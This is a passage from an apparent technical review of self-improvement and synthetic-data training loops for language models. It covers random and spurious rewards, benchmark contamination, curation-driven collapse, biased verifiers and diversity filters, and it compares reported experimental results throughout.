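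The method helped much less with anatomy questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Training on a rewritten anatomy textbook added at most 3.0 points, while letting the model look up passages in the book added 12.6. Kotha and colleagues suggest that rewriting helps most when the test questions come directly from the documents.

The model in these experiments improved without a stronger teacher or any selection of the best rewrites, probably because the documents supplied the facts and varied wording made them easier to learn. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2026) also used no stronger teacher. They trained a text generator on the pre-training documents and used it to write new ones. For the same amount of computation, adding these documents worked better than repeating the originals. It gave up to 60% of the improvement from having 20 times as much unique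 text.

Results conflict on whether a model can improve by training on text it wrote without documents to rewrite. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) found that OLMo-2 models of all sizes did not improve from naive training on their own text. But *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* reports gains from fine-tuning models on text they wrote from an empty prompt, with no selector. So even when a model trains only on its own outputs, an improvement does not prove that selection caused it.

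### Random choice against informed choice

To isolate selection, an experimenter can take one pool of outputs from one generator and train two copies of a model. One copy trains on outputs that the selector chose, and the other on the same number of outputs drawn at random. Let S₀ be the score before training, S_sel the score after training on selected outputs and S_rand the score after training on random ones. The total gain then splits into two parts:

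S_sel − S₀ = (S_rand − S₀) + (S_sel − S_rand).

The gain from random outputs, S_rand − S₀, includes the effects of practice with the format and of anything the generator contributed. Only S_sel − S_rand measures the effect of selection. Both copies should train on the same prompts, because a selector that can choose among prompts may pick more useful topics.

When Feng and colleagues made comparisons of this kind, data selected by an exact check worked better than unselected data, but data selected by Llama 3 worked no better than data selected at random.

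In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) at Meta made a similar comparison, but for tasks rather than answers. A large model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote questions about computer science papers, each with a marking scheme. A weak model with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion tried to answer them. The system accepted a question only if the strong model averaged at least 65%, the weak one scored below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points. Otherwise, Kimi-K2.6 used feedback on the failed question to write another. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average.

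Legal questions had the opposite problem. Kimi-K2.6's first versions were so hard that the weak model often scored zero on nearly every attempt, so reinforcement learning had little to compare. A judge model decided which questions to accept, without using fixed cut-offs. The weak model's average rose from 16% to 28%, and its scores on the same question varied more between attempts. This fits the earlier result that the variance of the reward determines how fast a model improves.

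Kulikov and colleagues then trained the weak model on either accepted tasks or the same number of ordinary ones. The last column of the table gives S_sel − S_rand as a share of the total gain.

| Test | Before training | After ordinary tasks | After accepted tasks | Share of gain due to the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, ordinary questions | 63.0 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 33% |
| Computer science, accepted questions | 36.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 50% |
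| Law (PRBench-Legal, graded by GPT-5) | 28.0 | 37.7 | 44.1 | 40% |
| Mathematics and physics (Principia) | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.5 | 36% |

In the comparison group, ordinary tasks produced half or more of the gain in every test. The rest can't be attributed to selection alone, because the loop rewrites tasks as well as accepting or rejecting them, and it uses much more computation per task. The experiment also doesn't demonstrate self-improvement, because a larger model wrote the tasks and graded the answers.

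Format mattered too. In the mathematics experiment, training on accepted tasks cut the share of replies that ran out of space from 24% to 4%. Kulikov and colleagues attribute about half of the accuracy gain to more concise reasoning.

### Random and wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning, a random reward is the equivalent of random choice. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. By the equation above, knowing which answers were right contributed only 7.7 points.

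They also found problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded each new attempt that gave that wrong answer. The table includes two prompt changes that involved no training.

| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.4 |
| Prompt: reply must open with a sentence about using Python | 64.4 |
| Prompt: irrelevant text added | about 69 |
| Reward for putting an answer in a box | 63.2 |
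| Random reward | 70.8 |
| Reward for a common wrong answer | 73.5 |
| Reward for the most common of 64 answers | 76.5 |
| Reward for the correct answer | 78.5 |

The figure for irrelevant text in the prompt comes from *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same group. By that figure, irrelevant text helped almost as much as training with random rewards.

Random and wrong rewards seldom helped models from other families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse, and the OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such conflicting results to how well each model already suits the task.

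### Why a random reward can raise scores

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B did in 65% of its replies. It could not run the code, so it also predicted the output. Replies with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of replies with code to as much as 96%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not have this tendency, and making it start with Python lowered its accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

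It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen any habit, because under GRPO a random reward raises an answer's probability as often as it lowers it. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a set proportion, usually 20%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but for a token at 0.85 the limit would be 1.02, above the maximum possible probability of 1. Clipping therefore restrains likely tokens less, and the model drifts toward what it already tends to write.

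Later experiments disagree about this explanation. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left performance flat under simpler algorithms but could raise or lower it considerably under GRPO and PPO. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

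Chen, Li and colleagues also calculated that the main part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio does not rule out the clipping explanation, because under random rewards the main part largely cancels out over many updates, while even a small bias from clipping can accumulate. Their training runs are stronger evidence against it.

### Test problems in the training data

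Wu and colleagues argue that the model's training data already included the test problems, which is known as benchmark contamination. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

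They then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model until it surpassed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding bad answers quickly ruined the model. This supports the contamination explanation, but long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memorisation.

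The results of Shao and colleagues support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Small differences on such short tests could be due to chance.

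*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in the models that seem to switch them from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it treated any question that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. That assumes part of what it set out to show, since a model could also have learned to solve some of those questions.

Chen, Li and colleagues dispute that contamination is the whole explanation. In one run, random rewards raised a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 before training became unstable. A smaller Qwen model, which may also have seen the test, did not improve similarly. They conclude that models that are already right most of the time benefit more from random rewards. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so this experiment cannot rule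 out memorization.

The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven prominent papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most understated how well the models performed before training. For example, *Absolute Zero* gives 64.8% for untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, compared with 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards*. If the model started at 64.8%, random rewards added 6 points rather than 21, and correct rewards added 14 rather than 29. These figures are rough, because a better test procedure might have raised the trained models' scores too. In the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues state that large gains from random rewards need not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

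### What a claim of self-improvement must show

To claim self-improvement, a developer must show that no stronger model wrote the outputs, the tasks or the corrections. If a stronger model judged the outputs, the developer should say so. To attribute the improvement to selection, the developer also needs a comparison model trained on the same number of randomly chosen outputs, with the same prompts, tools and training steps. In reinforcement learning, the comparison model can be trained with random rewards instead.

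Researchers should test the starting model as carefully as the trained one, with a suitable prompt, enough tokens to finish its answers and a scoring method that recognises them. They can then estimate how much of the remaining gain comes from formatting by comparing against another model rewarded only for using the correct format.

The test should use problems written after the model's training data was collected, or generated for the experiment. It also needs enough problems to keep the standard error small. At 75% accuracy on 500 problems, the standard error is about 1.9 points for one model and 2.7 for the difference between two independently tested models. The 7.7-point difference between correct and random rewards is well above that, but a difference of two or three points would not be. Training should also be repeated, because the standard error covers only the choice of problems,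 and the results of training with random rewards can vary widely between runs.

Finally, the gain should appear in more than one family of models. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods, one that trained on a single problem and one that rewarded the model's most common answer. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on Llama and OLMo.

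## What happens when the loop is repeated

One round of selection and retraining can improve a model. The fourth premise also requires the improved model to supply the candidates for the next round. Repeating the process lets gains build on one another, but it also repeats any error in the selector and uses up the variety that selection depends on.

### Training only on curated outputs

Ferbach and colleagues follow the loop to its end. In their model, each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. They assume that the reward has a highest value among the outputs the original model can produce, and that the outputs with this value have a positive total probability. Let p* be the original distribution restricted to those top outputs and rescaled to sum to one. If the model trains only on curated outputs, their Theorem 2.1 states that

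KL(p* ‖ p_t) → 0

as the number of rounds t grows. Outputs with equal rewards grow by the same factor, so the top outputs keep their original proportions to one another. The divergence is then just log(1/s), where s is the total probability of the top outputs, and it reaches zero when they are all that the model produces.

The table continues the earlier example of a chatbot whose short, detailed and polished replies have weights of 1, 2 and 4. The replies are picked from very large batches.

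| Rounds completed | Polished replies | Average weight | Variance of weights | Gain in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.60 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 25% | 2.13 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 47% | 2.76 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 68% | 3.30 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 91% | 3.81 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 3.99 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The gains compound at first, with the second round adding more than the first. They then shrink. Selection raises the average by replacing low-weight replies with high-weight ones, so it depends on differences between replies. Once nearly every reply is polished, the curator's choice makes almost no difference.

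The total variance available over all rounds is also limited. Each round raises the average weight by at least (K − 1)/K × Var(w) / w_max, and the average can never exceed w_max. Adding up the rounds shows that the variances together come to at most

K/(K − 1) × w_max × (w_max − E₀[w]),

where E₀[w] is the starting average. For four-way choices in the example, the limit is 12.8. A sum of infinitely many variances can stay below a fixed limit only if they fall toward zero.

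More variety survives when more outputs share the highest reward. If a program accepts every right answer, they all share that reward, and the theorem predicts that all correct methods survive in their original proportions. If only one picture has the highest reward, only that picture remains. Real loops lose more variety than the theorem predicts, because it assumes unlimited samples and a finite sample can miss rare outputs.

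### Keeping some reference data

The outcome changes if the developer adds reference data, from people or from the original model, in every round. Let λ be the number of curated outputs for each reference output, and let the first model match the reference data. Theorem 2.3 guarantees that in every later round

E_t[w] ≥ E_ref[w] + λ/(1 + λ)³ × (K − 1)/K × Var_ref(w) / w_max.

The reward therefore stays above its starting value, but the guaranteed improvement is small and does not grow with the number of rounds. With four-way choices and one curated reply for every nine reference replies, the chatbot's average weight is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.013. The actual gain in the first round is about 0.033.

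Theorem 2.4 restates the earlier limit on how common an output can become as a limit on KL divergence. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), then

KL(p_t ‖ p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

In the example, curated replies make up a tenth of the next training set, and a four-way choice can at most quadruple any reply's share. So if no reply is currently more than M times as common as in the reference data, none will be more than 0.9 + 0.4M times as common after the next round. Starting from M = 1, this limit rises to 1.3, 1.42 and 1.47, approaching the earlier limit of 1.5. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 1.5, or 0.41 nats.

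For very large K and an unchanging reward, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* gives a formula for the distribution on which the loop settles:

p(y) = (1 − η) × p_ref(y) × Z / (Z − η × w(y)).

Here η is the curated share of the training data, and Z is the final average weight, whose value must make the probabilities sum to one. For the chatbot, the formula gives these results.

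| Reference share of training data | Short | Detailed | Polished | Final average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 31% | 12% | 1.66 |
| 50% | 38% | 26% | 35% | 2.33 |
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 86% | 3.64 |
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 |

Reference data puts back the replies that selection removes, so a developer cannot have all of the gain and all of the variety.

Ferbach and colleagues saw both outcomes with a small generator that produced points in eight clusters. They rewarded points near one cluster. When they trained the generator only on curated points, it ended up producing only that cluster. When half of the training data was real, the generator remained stable and produced more points near the favoured cluster.

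### A verifier that is slightly wrong

These theorems measure progress by the selector's own reward. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead examines whether the model gets closer to the truth when the verifier is biased.

The simplest case is estimating a single number. Suppose the true value is 10 and measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. A developer has only a few real measurements, which average 9.6. The model generates many new measurements around 9.6 with the same scatter. A verifier accepts those between 9.2 and 11.2, a range centred on 10.2, and the average of the accepted measurements becomes the new estimate.

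The range cuts off more low measurements than high ones, so the estimate rises to 10.03. Repeating the procedure gives 10.15, 10.19 and 10.20, after which the estimate stops changing. The error falls from 0.40 to 0.03 in the first round, then rises to 0.20.

The early improvement comes from reduced variance. Another small set of real measurements might have averaged 10.4, and one round would have moved that estimate to 10.26. The two estimates began 0.8 apart and are 0.23 apart after one round, so the result depends much less on which measurements the developer collected. But both are moving toward 10.2, the centre of the verifier's range, rather than toward 10.

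Yi and colleagues extend this to linear regression. After one round, the error has three parts: random error from the limited number of synthetic examples, what remains of the original random error, and bias from the verifier. The round helps if it reduces the original random error by more than the other two parts combined.

Their Theorem 4.1 shows that the estimate's expected squared distance from the verifier's centre shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from sampling noise. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit, the noise disappears and the model converges on the verifier's centre. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change where the model converges. With an unbiased verifier, the model converges on the truth, though only after many rounds. A mild bias makes the early gains stall or partly reverse, and a large one leaves the model worse than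 it began. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the estimate toward a centre, so random errors accumulate.

The estimate also converges only if the verifier rejects both numbers that are too high and numbers that are too low. Yi and colleagues show that if it rejects only those that are too high, the estimate keeps falling without limit. A reward model that always gives longer replies higher scores might have a similar effect, since there is no length at which the score stops rising. Over-optimising a reward model likewise raises quality at first and then lowers it.

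### Forty rounds of handwritten digits

Yi and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images, used a verifier to score its outputs for realism, and retrained the generator on the top 10% for each digit. Selecting separately for each digit kept the easiest digits from dominating the training data.

FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. With the strongest verifier, FID fell quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 after 40 rounds of retraining. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Retraining without a verifier severely degraded the images.

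Some of the improvement came from outside the generator's 500 images, because the strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000. Its accept-or-reject decisions in effect gave the generator some of the information in the other 59,500. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and the weakest ones led to an early plateau or a decline. Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the narrow range of the first 500 images and partly to the verifier, which rejected too many hard-to-generate digits.

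They also ran Feng and colleagues' news-summary experiment for 15 rounds, using SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. In each round, the model wrote one summary per article, and they retrained it on the one-eighth of summaries that shared the most words with professional ones. Its scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while retraining on unfiltered summaries produced no meaningful improvement.

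The selector had the professional summaries and measured the same word overlap as the final test, so this test does not show the effect of a biased verifier, and the plateau must have another cause. One possible cause is a lack of variety. With only one summary per article, the selector could choose among articles but not between summaries of the same article.

### A small supply of good answers

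More optimistically, *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can approach perfect accuracy on a set of problems even if most of the outside help it receives is wrong. The proof borrows from boosting, a classic method that builds an accurate classifier out of weak ones by concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

In each round, the model attempts every problem k times, and an exact checker picks out a right answer if there is one. The problems the model failed go to an outside source, such as a group of people, which answers at least a share β of them correctly. Nobody checks these outside answers, so both right and wrong ones enter the training data. Their total weight in each round is a small constant, α, while each checked answer has a weight of 1.

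The number of failed problems shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − β per round. Because α is constant, each outside answer has more weight as fewer problems remain. When the outside source finally gets a problem right, that answer has enough weight relative to the earlier wrong ones that the model produces it at least a fraction β of the time. Repeated sampling then produces the correct answer, the checker confirms it, and it soon makes up most of the training data for that problem.

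To bring the error rate down to ε, the proof requires

T ≥ log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds. With β = 0.1 and α = ε = 0.05, that is 58 rounds. For 7,000 problems, the model would also need about 170 attempts at each problem in every round.

The proof makes three strong assumptions: the checker never errs, the model fits its training data perfectly, and the outside source correctly solves a share β of any set of problems, however hard. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption could fail, since people who have solved the easy problems will probably solve fewer of those that remain. They suggest that people could keep up by correcting the improved model's near misses. The theorem also covers only the problems used in training, not new ones.

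The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on the school math problems of GSM8K and the short Python tasks of MBPP. The original Gemma model was the outside source. It had a fixed number of attempts per round, so it could try each problem more times as fewer remained. Except in the first two rows, the table gives the percentage solved after five rounds.

| Training | GSM8K, test problems | GSM8K, training problems in 8 attempts | MBPP, test problems | MBPP, training problems in 32 attempts |
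|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 62.6 | 27.4 | 69.8 |
| One round on human solutions | 36.9 | 74.4 | 25.8 | 99.7 |
| Own outputs, unfiltered | 15.3 | 39.3 | 19.4 | 39.6 |
| Own outputs, right answers only | 37.1 | 72.8 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| Right answers plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0 | 78.3 | 33.4 | 74.9 |
| Right answers plus outside answers to failed problems | 44.6 | 84.3 | 32.8 | 84.0 |

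On MBPP, filtering alone raised test accuracy but left the share of training problems solved in 32 attempts almost unchanged. Adding outside answers to failed problems raised that share by 14 points but barely improved test scores. MBPP has only 374 training problems, which may be too few for the model to learn methods that work on other problems.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. It used an answer key to choose which of the outside source's answers to pass on, which the theorem does not require. The loop with outside answers also used many more samples than filtering alone. On GSM8K, it kept more than half of its advantage on test problems when the outside answers were given for random problems rather than failed ones, so extra data explains more of the gain than the focus on failures does.

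The results of Yi and Amin are compatible because their verifiers differ. Yi and colleagues study a verifier with a constant bias, which pushes the model in the same wrong direction every round. Amin and colleagues' verifier has no bias, and in that case Yi and colleagues also predict convergence on the truth. The outside answers have a separate role, which is to introduce solutions the model might never have sampled.

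Lasting improvement probably needs new judgements as well as new answers. Meta, for example, collected human comparisons in every cycle for its chat characters.

### Users whose tastes change

New human judgements are less independent than they seem if the model influences the people who make them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, from October 2026, represents users' tastes as a list of numbers that moves a little toward the model's average output after every round:

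new taste = (1 − b) × old taste + b × average features of the outputs,

where b is the speed of adaptation. The users then select the next round's training data according to their new taste.

Without reference data, the loop can settle on any single kind of output. If one kind is common enough at the start and close enough to users' tastes, selection makes it more common, exposure makes users like it more, and the next selection favours it more strongly. Users' approval ends at its maximum, so a developer who tracked only approval would conclude that the loop had been a complete success.

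In an experiment on CIFAR-10, simulated users began with a preference for aeroplanes, and the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When users began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. These runs show that the starting preference matters, but they provide little evidence about the effect of changing tastes, because a fixed preference for aeroplanes would have produced nearly the same result. Varying the speed of adaptation did not change the overall pattern.

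The paper proves that, with enough reference data, the model and its users settle on a single outcome, whatever the starting point. When 90% of each training set consisted of real pictures, the classes stayed close to equal in both experiments. The proof does not cover this case, because with the selection strength used in the experiment, its condition holds only if curated outputs make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. The paper states that its constants describe the worst case, and the experiment suggests that far less reference data is enough.

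The choice of reference data also matters. In one experiment, the goal was for frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. All four fell below 8% when the reference data had equal numbers of all ten classes and half of the data was real, but they stayed above it when the reference data was chosen to protect them, even though only a third of the data was real. The smaller set cost slightly more because these four classes were more expensive to collect.

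### A selector that sees only part of the data

Selection can also remove variety even when nobody has a preference. A hospital that generates synthetic patient records might keep those that most resemble its own patients' records, and so discard realistic records of conditions it rarely treats. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, June 2026) studies this kind of selection, where whoever selects the data sees only part of the population.

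In their mathematical model, the selector draws samples from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps those closest to a local target. They prove that the average moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, even if the developer keeps all earlier data. The variance falls at least as fast as t^(−ψ), where t is the number of rounds. If ψ were 0.5, the variance would fall roughly tenfold in the first 100 rounds and another tenfold by round 10,000, so most of the loss comes early.

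This is an exception to the finding that accumulating data prevents collapse. In the same model without selection, accumulation preserves about 99% of the original variance on average when each round adds 200 samples. Random errors in different rounds partly cancel, but a selector with a partial view errs in the same direction every time. The original data also becomes a smaller share of the growing dataset, falling to 1% after 99 rounds. Ferbach and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the reference data at a constant share.

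Qiao and colleagues tested several selectors on CIFAR-10, using reference sets that each covered the classes unevenly. The table shows the results after ten rounds. Recall measures how much of the variety in real pictures the generator reproduces.

| Selection method | FID (lower is better) | Recall (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 |
| Closest to the centres of several clusters | 102 | 0.40 |
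| Closest to the average real picture | 116 | 0.35 |
| Matching the spread of real pictures | 115 | 0.47 |
| Shared reference, averaged across parties | 85 | 0.57 |
| Shared references, one per party | 71 | 0.58 |

Two of the three ordinary selectors produced worse FID scores than random choice, and all three reduced recall. The same selectors helped when each reference set was a representative sample. They also beat random choice on pictures of faces, probably because faces share so much structure that even a skewed sample captures most of it.

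The last two methods combine information from ten parties without exchanging their original pictures. One computes a single artificial reference set that lies between the data of all the parties. The other computes a separate set for each party, which lies between that party's pictures and the generated ones, and then selects pictures that together score well across all the parties. Both methods gave the selector information about more of the data and improved FID and recall, but they depend on the parties together covering the data's full range.

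### Filtering for varied text

When no reference data is available, a developer can select for variety directly. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, published in October 2026, tested a filter that measures how much a document repeats itself. For each word position i, it finds Λᵢ, the length of the shortest phrase starting there that has not appeared earlier in the document. The estimated entropy rate, in bits per word, is

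n × log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ),

where n is the number of words. In "the cat sat and the cat sat down", the second "the" begins a repeated phrase that becomes new only at its fourth word, so its Λ is 4. The eight lengths add up to 14, which gives 1.7 bits per word. Eight different words would give 3 bits.

Mitchell fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own documents for six generations. Each generation wrote 80 documents, and 40 of them became training data for the next. Keeping the 40 with the highest entropy rate gave 42% more distinct three-word phrases, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition than keeping 40 at random.

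Another filter used the model's own log-probabilities to keep the documents in which it had been least certain of the next word. This did not significantly improve any of these three measures. Before any fine-tuning, the model's uncertainty mostly reflected how familiar each topic was. After one generation, the standard deviation of the scores had fallen from 2.17 to 0.13, and the differences between documents were so small that the filter selected almost at random.

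The entropy-rate filter slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it. The documents it selected in the first generation averaged 3.98 bits per word, while those written by the sixth-generation model averaged 1.43, compared with 0.79 under random selection. An AI judge rated the final documents 2.35 out of 5 for coherence, against 2.20 for those from random selection, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 73% to about 65% with every method, including the filter.

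### Training a model to try different solutions

In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (September 2026), Fithian, Skobelev and Han use fine-tuning to widen the range of solutions a model tries. For each programming problem, the model writes five solutions in turn. Each new prompt includes the earlier solutions and asks for a different one. The researchers then remove the earlier solutions from the prompts and fine-tune the model on all five, as if it had written each one independently. They do not check whether the solutions work.

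The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen3-4B solved before and after this training. The last column gives the change in the 100-attempt score after fine-tuning on five solutions the model wrote independently.

| Benchmark | One attempt | 100 attempts | 100 attempts, change with independent solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7 → 73.5 | 85.1 → 96.0 | +0.7 |
| MBPP+ | 66.5 → 64.8 | 74.9 → 87.4 | +1.8 |
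| DS-1000 | 35.7 → 29.3 | 50.7 → 63.2 | −3.4 |

When the researchers trained on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, the 100-attempt scores still rose by 7 to 17 points, so the gains did not depend on practising the test problems. In tests of nine models, those with the least varied solutions gained the most, while some models that already varied their solutions lost coverage.

This kind of training does not select anything, and it makes a single answer less reliable. In a repeated loop, it might restore coverage between rounds of selection, so that a checker again has different solutions to choose from. Fithian and colleagues suggest alternating it with reinforcement learning, which tends to turn success over many attempts into success on the first. They tested only one cycle of their method, so it is unknown whether alternating the two would keep improving a model.

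## How far the gains carry over to other tasks and traits

The fourth premise also requires gains to carry over. A model that trains on correct solutions to short sums might do better on other short sums, on longer sums, or on tasks with no selected outputs, such as physics problems. Gains on new problems of the same kind are common, but overfitting can limit them, as it apparently did in ReST-EM's second round on programming problems. Harder problems and different tasks are a stricter test because the selected outputs contain no examples of them.

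### From short sums to long ones

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer with 14 million parameters on two million correctly answered sums of numbers with up to ten digits. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums of numbers one digit longer than before. The researchers then trained it on those answers and all the earlier data, without supplying correct answers to the longer sums.

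Without a filter, accuracy collapsed within ten rounds. Many wrong answers had digits missing, so the researchers discarded answers much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. With this filter, the model still answered more than 98% of 70-digit sums correctly after 60 rounds, and it could add numbers of up to about 75 digits.

Multiplication needed a second filter, so the researchers trained five copies of the model from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four copies agreed on it. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit one, single copies were right 31% of the time on average, while answers that passed the vote were right 93.3% of the time. Voting works because the copies tend to make different mistakes, so they are less likely to agree on a wrong answer. With both filters, near-perfect accuracy extended from five-digit to nine-digit numbers by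 round 31.

The model had to find the shortest path between two points in a maze. It started with paths of up to 9 steps and reached about 30 when the researchers kept only answers on which three copies of the model agreed. This filter worked about as well as a program that checked whether every move was legal.

The filters did not need an answer key because the rules of arithmetic determine the answer to every longer sum. In principle, the original two million examples already contained the necessary information. The researchers did add some knowledge, since the length filter relies on longer problems having longer answers.

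Errors that get past the filters can build up. If each round preserved only 98% of the previous round's accuracy, 60 rounds would leave about 30% of the original accuracy. Lee and colleagues call this decline an error avalanche. To find out how many errors would cause one, they added wrong answers to the training data for an easier form of addition, with the digits written in reverse order. The model tolerated errors up to a certain level, beyond which accuracy on longer sums crashed. It tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five. Missing digits and digits that were off by one did more harm than random numbers, probably because a model can learn a consistent mistake as if it were part of the rule. Further training did not correct the mistakes already in the data, and the model became less likely to solve those sums.

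This method requires an endless supply of problems, a way to rank them by difficulty, and a model that can already solve problems slightly harder than those it has trained on. The model failed the last condition on multiplication when it did not write out its intermediate steps. Sums can easily be ranked by their number of digits, but legal arguments and mathematical proofs have no comparable measure.

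### Logic puzzles judged by the model itself

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested larger, pretrained models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, if Ann says that Bob is a knave and Bob says that they are both knights, Bob cannot be telling the truth, because Ann would then be a knight who had lied. So Bob is a knave, and Ann, who said so, is a knight. The number of possible combinations of knights and knaves grows from four with two people to 256 with eight.

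The researchers, most of them at Google, had Gemma 3 4B write several solutions to puzzles with two or three people and then judge each solution many times. When the verdicts mostly agreed, they used the solution as an accepted or rejected example. They then trained the model to make accepted solutions more likely relative to rejected ones. For comparison, they also ran the method with an oracle's verdicts in place of the model's. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

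| Model and training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One round, own judgements | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| One round, own judgements and revisions | 75.8 | 46.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Three rounds, own judgements | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Two rounds, own judgements, the second on 4–5 people | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
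| One round, oracle | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| One round with own judgements, then one with oracle | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 | 53.2 |
| Two rounds, oracle, the second on 4–5 people | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 77.7 | 51.9 | 24.4 | 47.5 |
| One round, own judgements and revisions | 84.8 | 58.7 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
| One round, oracle | 86.8 | 60.3 | 27.0 | 53.6 |

Training on small puzzles helped with larger ones. On puzzles with six to eight people, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 10.3% to about 20% when it trained using only its own judgements. The best runs with an oracle reached about 30%. One of these used the oracle only on puzzles with two or three people, so accurate judgements of easy problems helped the model more than its own judgements of harder ones.

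The 12-billion-parameter model nearly matched its oracle overall, but the comparison favours self-judgement because the model could revise its solutions using its own feedback, while the oracle only sorted first attempts. The oracle also had only one round, and a second round had helped the smaller model considerably. On the largest puzzles, neither method gained much more than three percentage points. A model with 1 billion parameters gained almost nothing from its own judgements and got worse in most settings.

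Qi and colleagues found that training barely changed the share of puzzles the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. So the training seems to have made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, without enabling it to solve many more puzzles.

The same method helped less on ordinary reasoning benchmarks. The researchers trained on 20,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and science questions without easily checked answers. The table shows accuracy before and after training, in percent.

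| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2 → 89.0 | 90.2 → 90.6 |
| MATH-500 | 75.8 → 77.4 | 73.5 → 76.0 |
| Hardest MATH problems | 53.7 → 55.1 | 49.7 → 51.5 |
| Word problems with tables | 84.5 → 87.4 | 91.9 → 92.3 |
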